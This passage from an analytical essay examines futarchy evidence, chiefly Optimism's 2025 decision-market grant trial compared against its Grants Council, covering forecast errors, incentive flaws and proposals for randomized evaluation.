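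Supporters of futarchy, Hanson's proposal for government by decision market, have tested it on past decisions and in live trials. Weidener and Shilina (2025) took proposals from VitaDAO, an online collective that funds research on ageing, and simulated which ones a futarchy would have preferred. The model's preference matched the collective's actual vote in every case. But no one traded in the simulation, so no one had a chance to lie, and the results don't show whether a market would work.

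In 2025, Optimism, a blockchain network whose users help govern its spending, ran a live trial in which a market and the network's existing Grants Council each chose five projects from the same list of 22. Each chosen project would receive 100,000 of the network's OP tokens. The grants were meant to increase the value of the assets that users deposit with projects on Optimism's family of networks. Forecasters in the market estimated how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days if it received a grant, and the market chose the five projects with the highest estimates.

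According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people made 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Forecasters bet with play tokens and couldn't lose real money. In its plan for the trial, Optimism had promised rewards to the top forecasters and extra play tokens to people who already took part in its governance, but almost nine in ten forecasters were newcomers.

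The market and the council agreed on two projects. The market's other three choices did better than the council's by about $32.5 million in total. Almost all of that difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of a grant. Among the selected projects, the market picked the two best performers and the worst. Optimism cautiously concludes that the market did at least as well as the council.

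*InfoFi Domain*, a report by people who helped to run the trial, credits the market with a 219-fold improvement over the council, because deposits grew by $61.50 for each token the market awarded and by $0.28 for each token the council awarded. The ratio is so large mainly because the council's figure is close to zero. With one more point in the council's ranking, Balancer & Beets, the star performer on the market's list, would have been on the council's list too.

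The forecasts were poor. For the five winning projects, they added up to about $239 million of growth, roughly $200 million too much. The top-ranked project, Rocket Pool, was forecast to gain $59 million and gained nothing, apparently because forecasters were confused about which deposits counted. Optimism suggests several reasons why the forecasts were generally too high, including the lack of any real loss for being wrong, the market's starting level, and attempts to influence which projects won.

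The rewards may have made this worse. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) describes a ranking based three quarters on percentage profit and one quarter on absolute profit. When only those near the top win anything, a forecaster can improve their chances with a risky bet that has no expected profit. A strictly proper score would not encourage such bets. The Uniswap Foundation said it planned a companion trial in which forecasters would deposit a digital currency tied to the dollar, which would give them something to lose.

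Optimism's trial allows a partial check on rejected options, because the council gave the same grant to five projects that the market had turned down. The condition in the forecasters' question therefore came true for those projects too. Optimism reports that the forecasts were too high for all the projects, so forecasters didn't put these five below their true prospects, which is what happens in the lie about A. They could still have understated the five relative to the winners. The council also picked these five for their promise, so we can't assume the same result for the other rejected projects.

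The council was also a doubtful benchmark. One participant commented under the published results that council members had received little more than a list of names and had left some votes blank. The participant thought a random selection from the list would have been a better comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process.

Another problem is that the forecasters estimated how much a project would grow with a grant, not how much difference the grant would make. A project that would gain 50 million dollars with a grant and 49 million without one ranks above a project that would gain 20 million with a grant and nothing without one, even though the grant adds only 1 million to the first project and 20 million to the second. To choose well, Optimism would also need honest forecasts of how much each project would grow without a grant.

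Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later tried to measure the grants' effect by comparing projects just above and just below the market's cut-off, where the fifth and sixth places had almost identical forecasts. Projects with grants from the market seemed to grow faster, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for each project's earlier growth. The comparison, between 5 projects with grants from the market and 17 without, is also hard to interpret because the council gave grants to 5 of those 17, including the project in sixth place.

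A future round could provide more information by awarding four grants to the projects with the highest forecasts and drawing the fifth winner at random from the other 18, with payouts on that project multiplied by 18. Forecasters would then have a reason to be honest about all 22 projects. Twenty random tests would be enough to detect a lie as large as reporting 0.2 instead of 0.5, but collecting them would take 20 rounds at one random grant per round.
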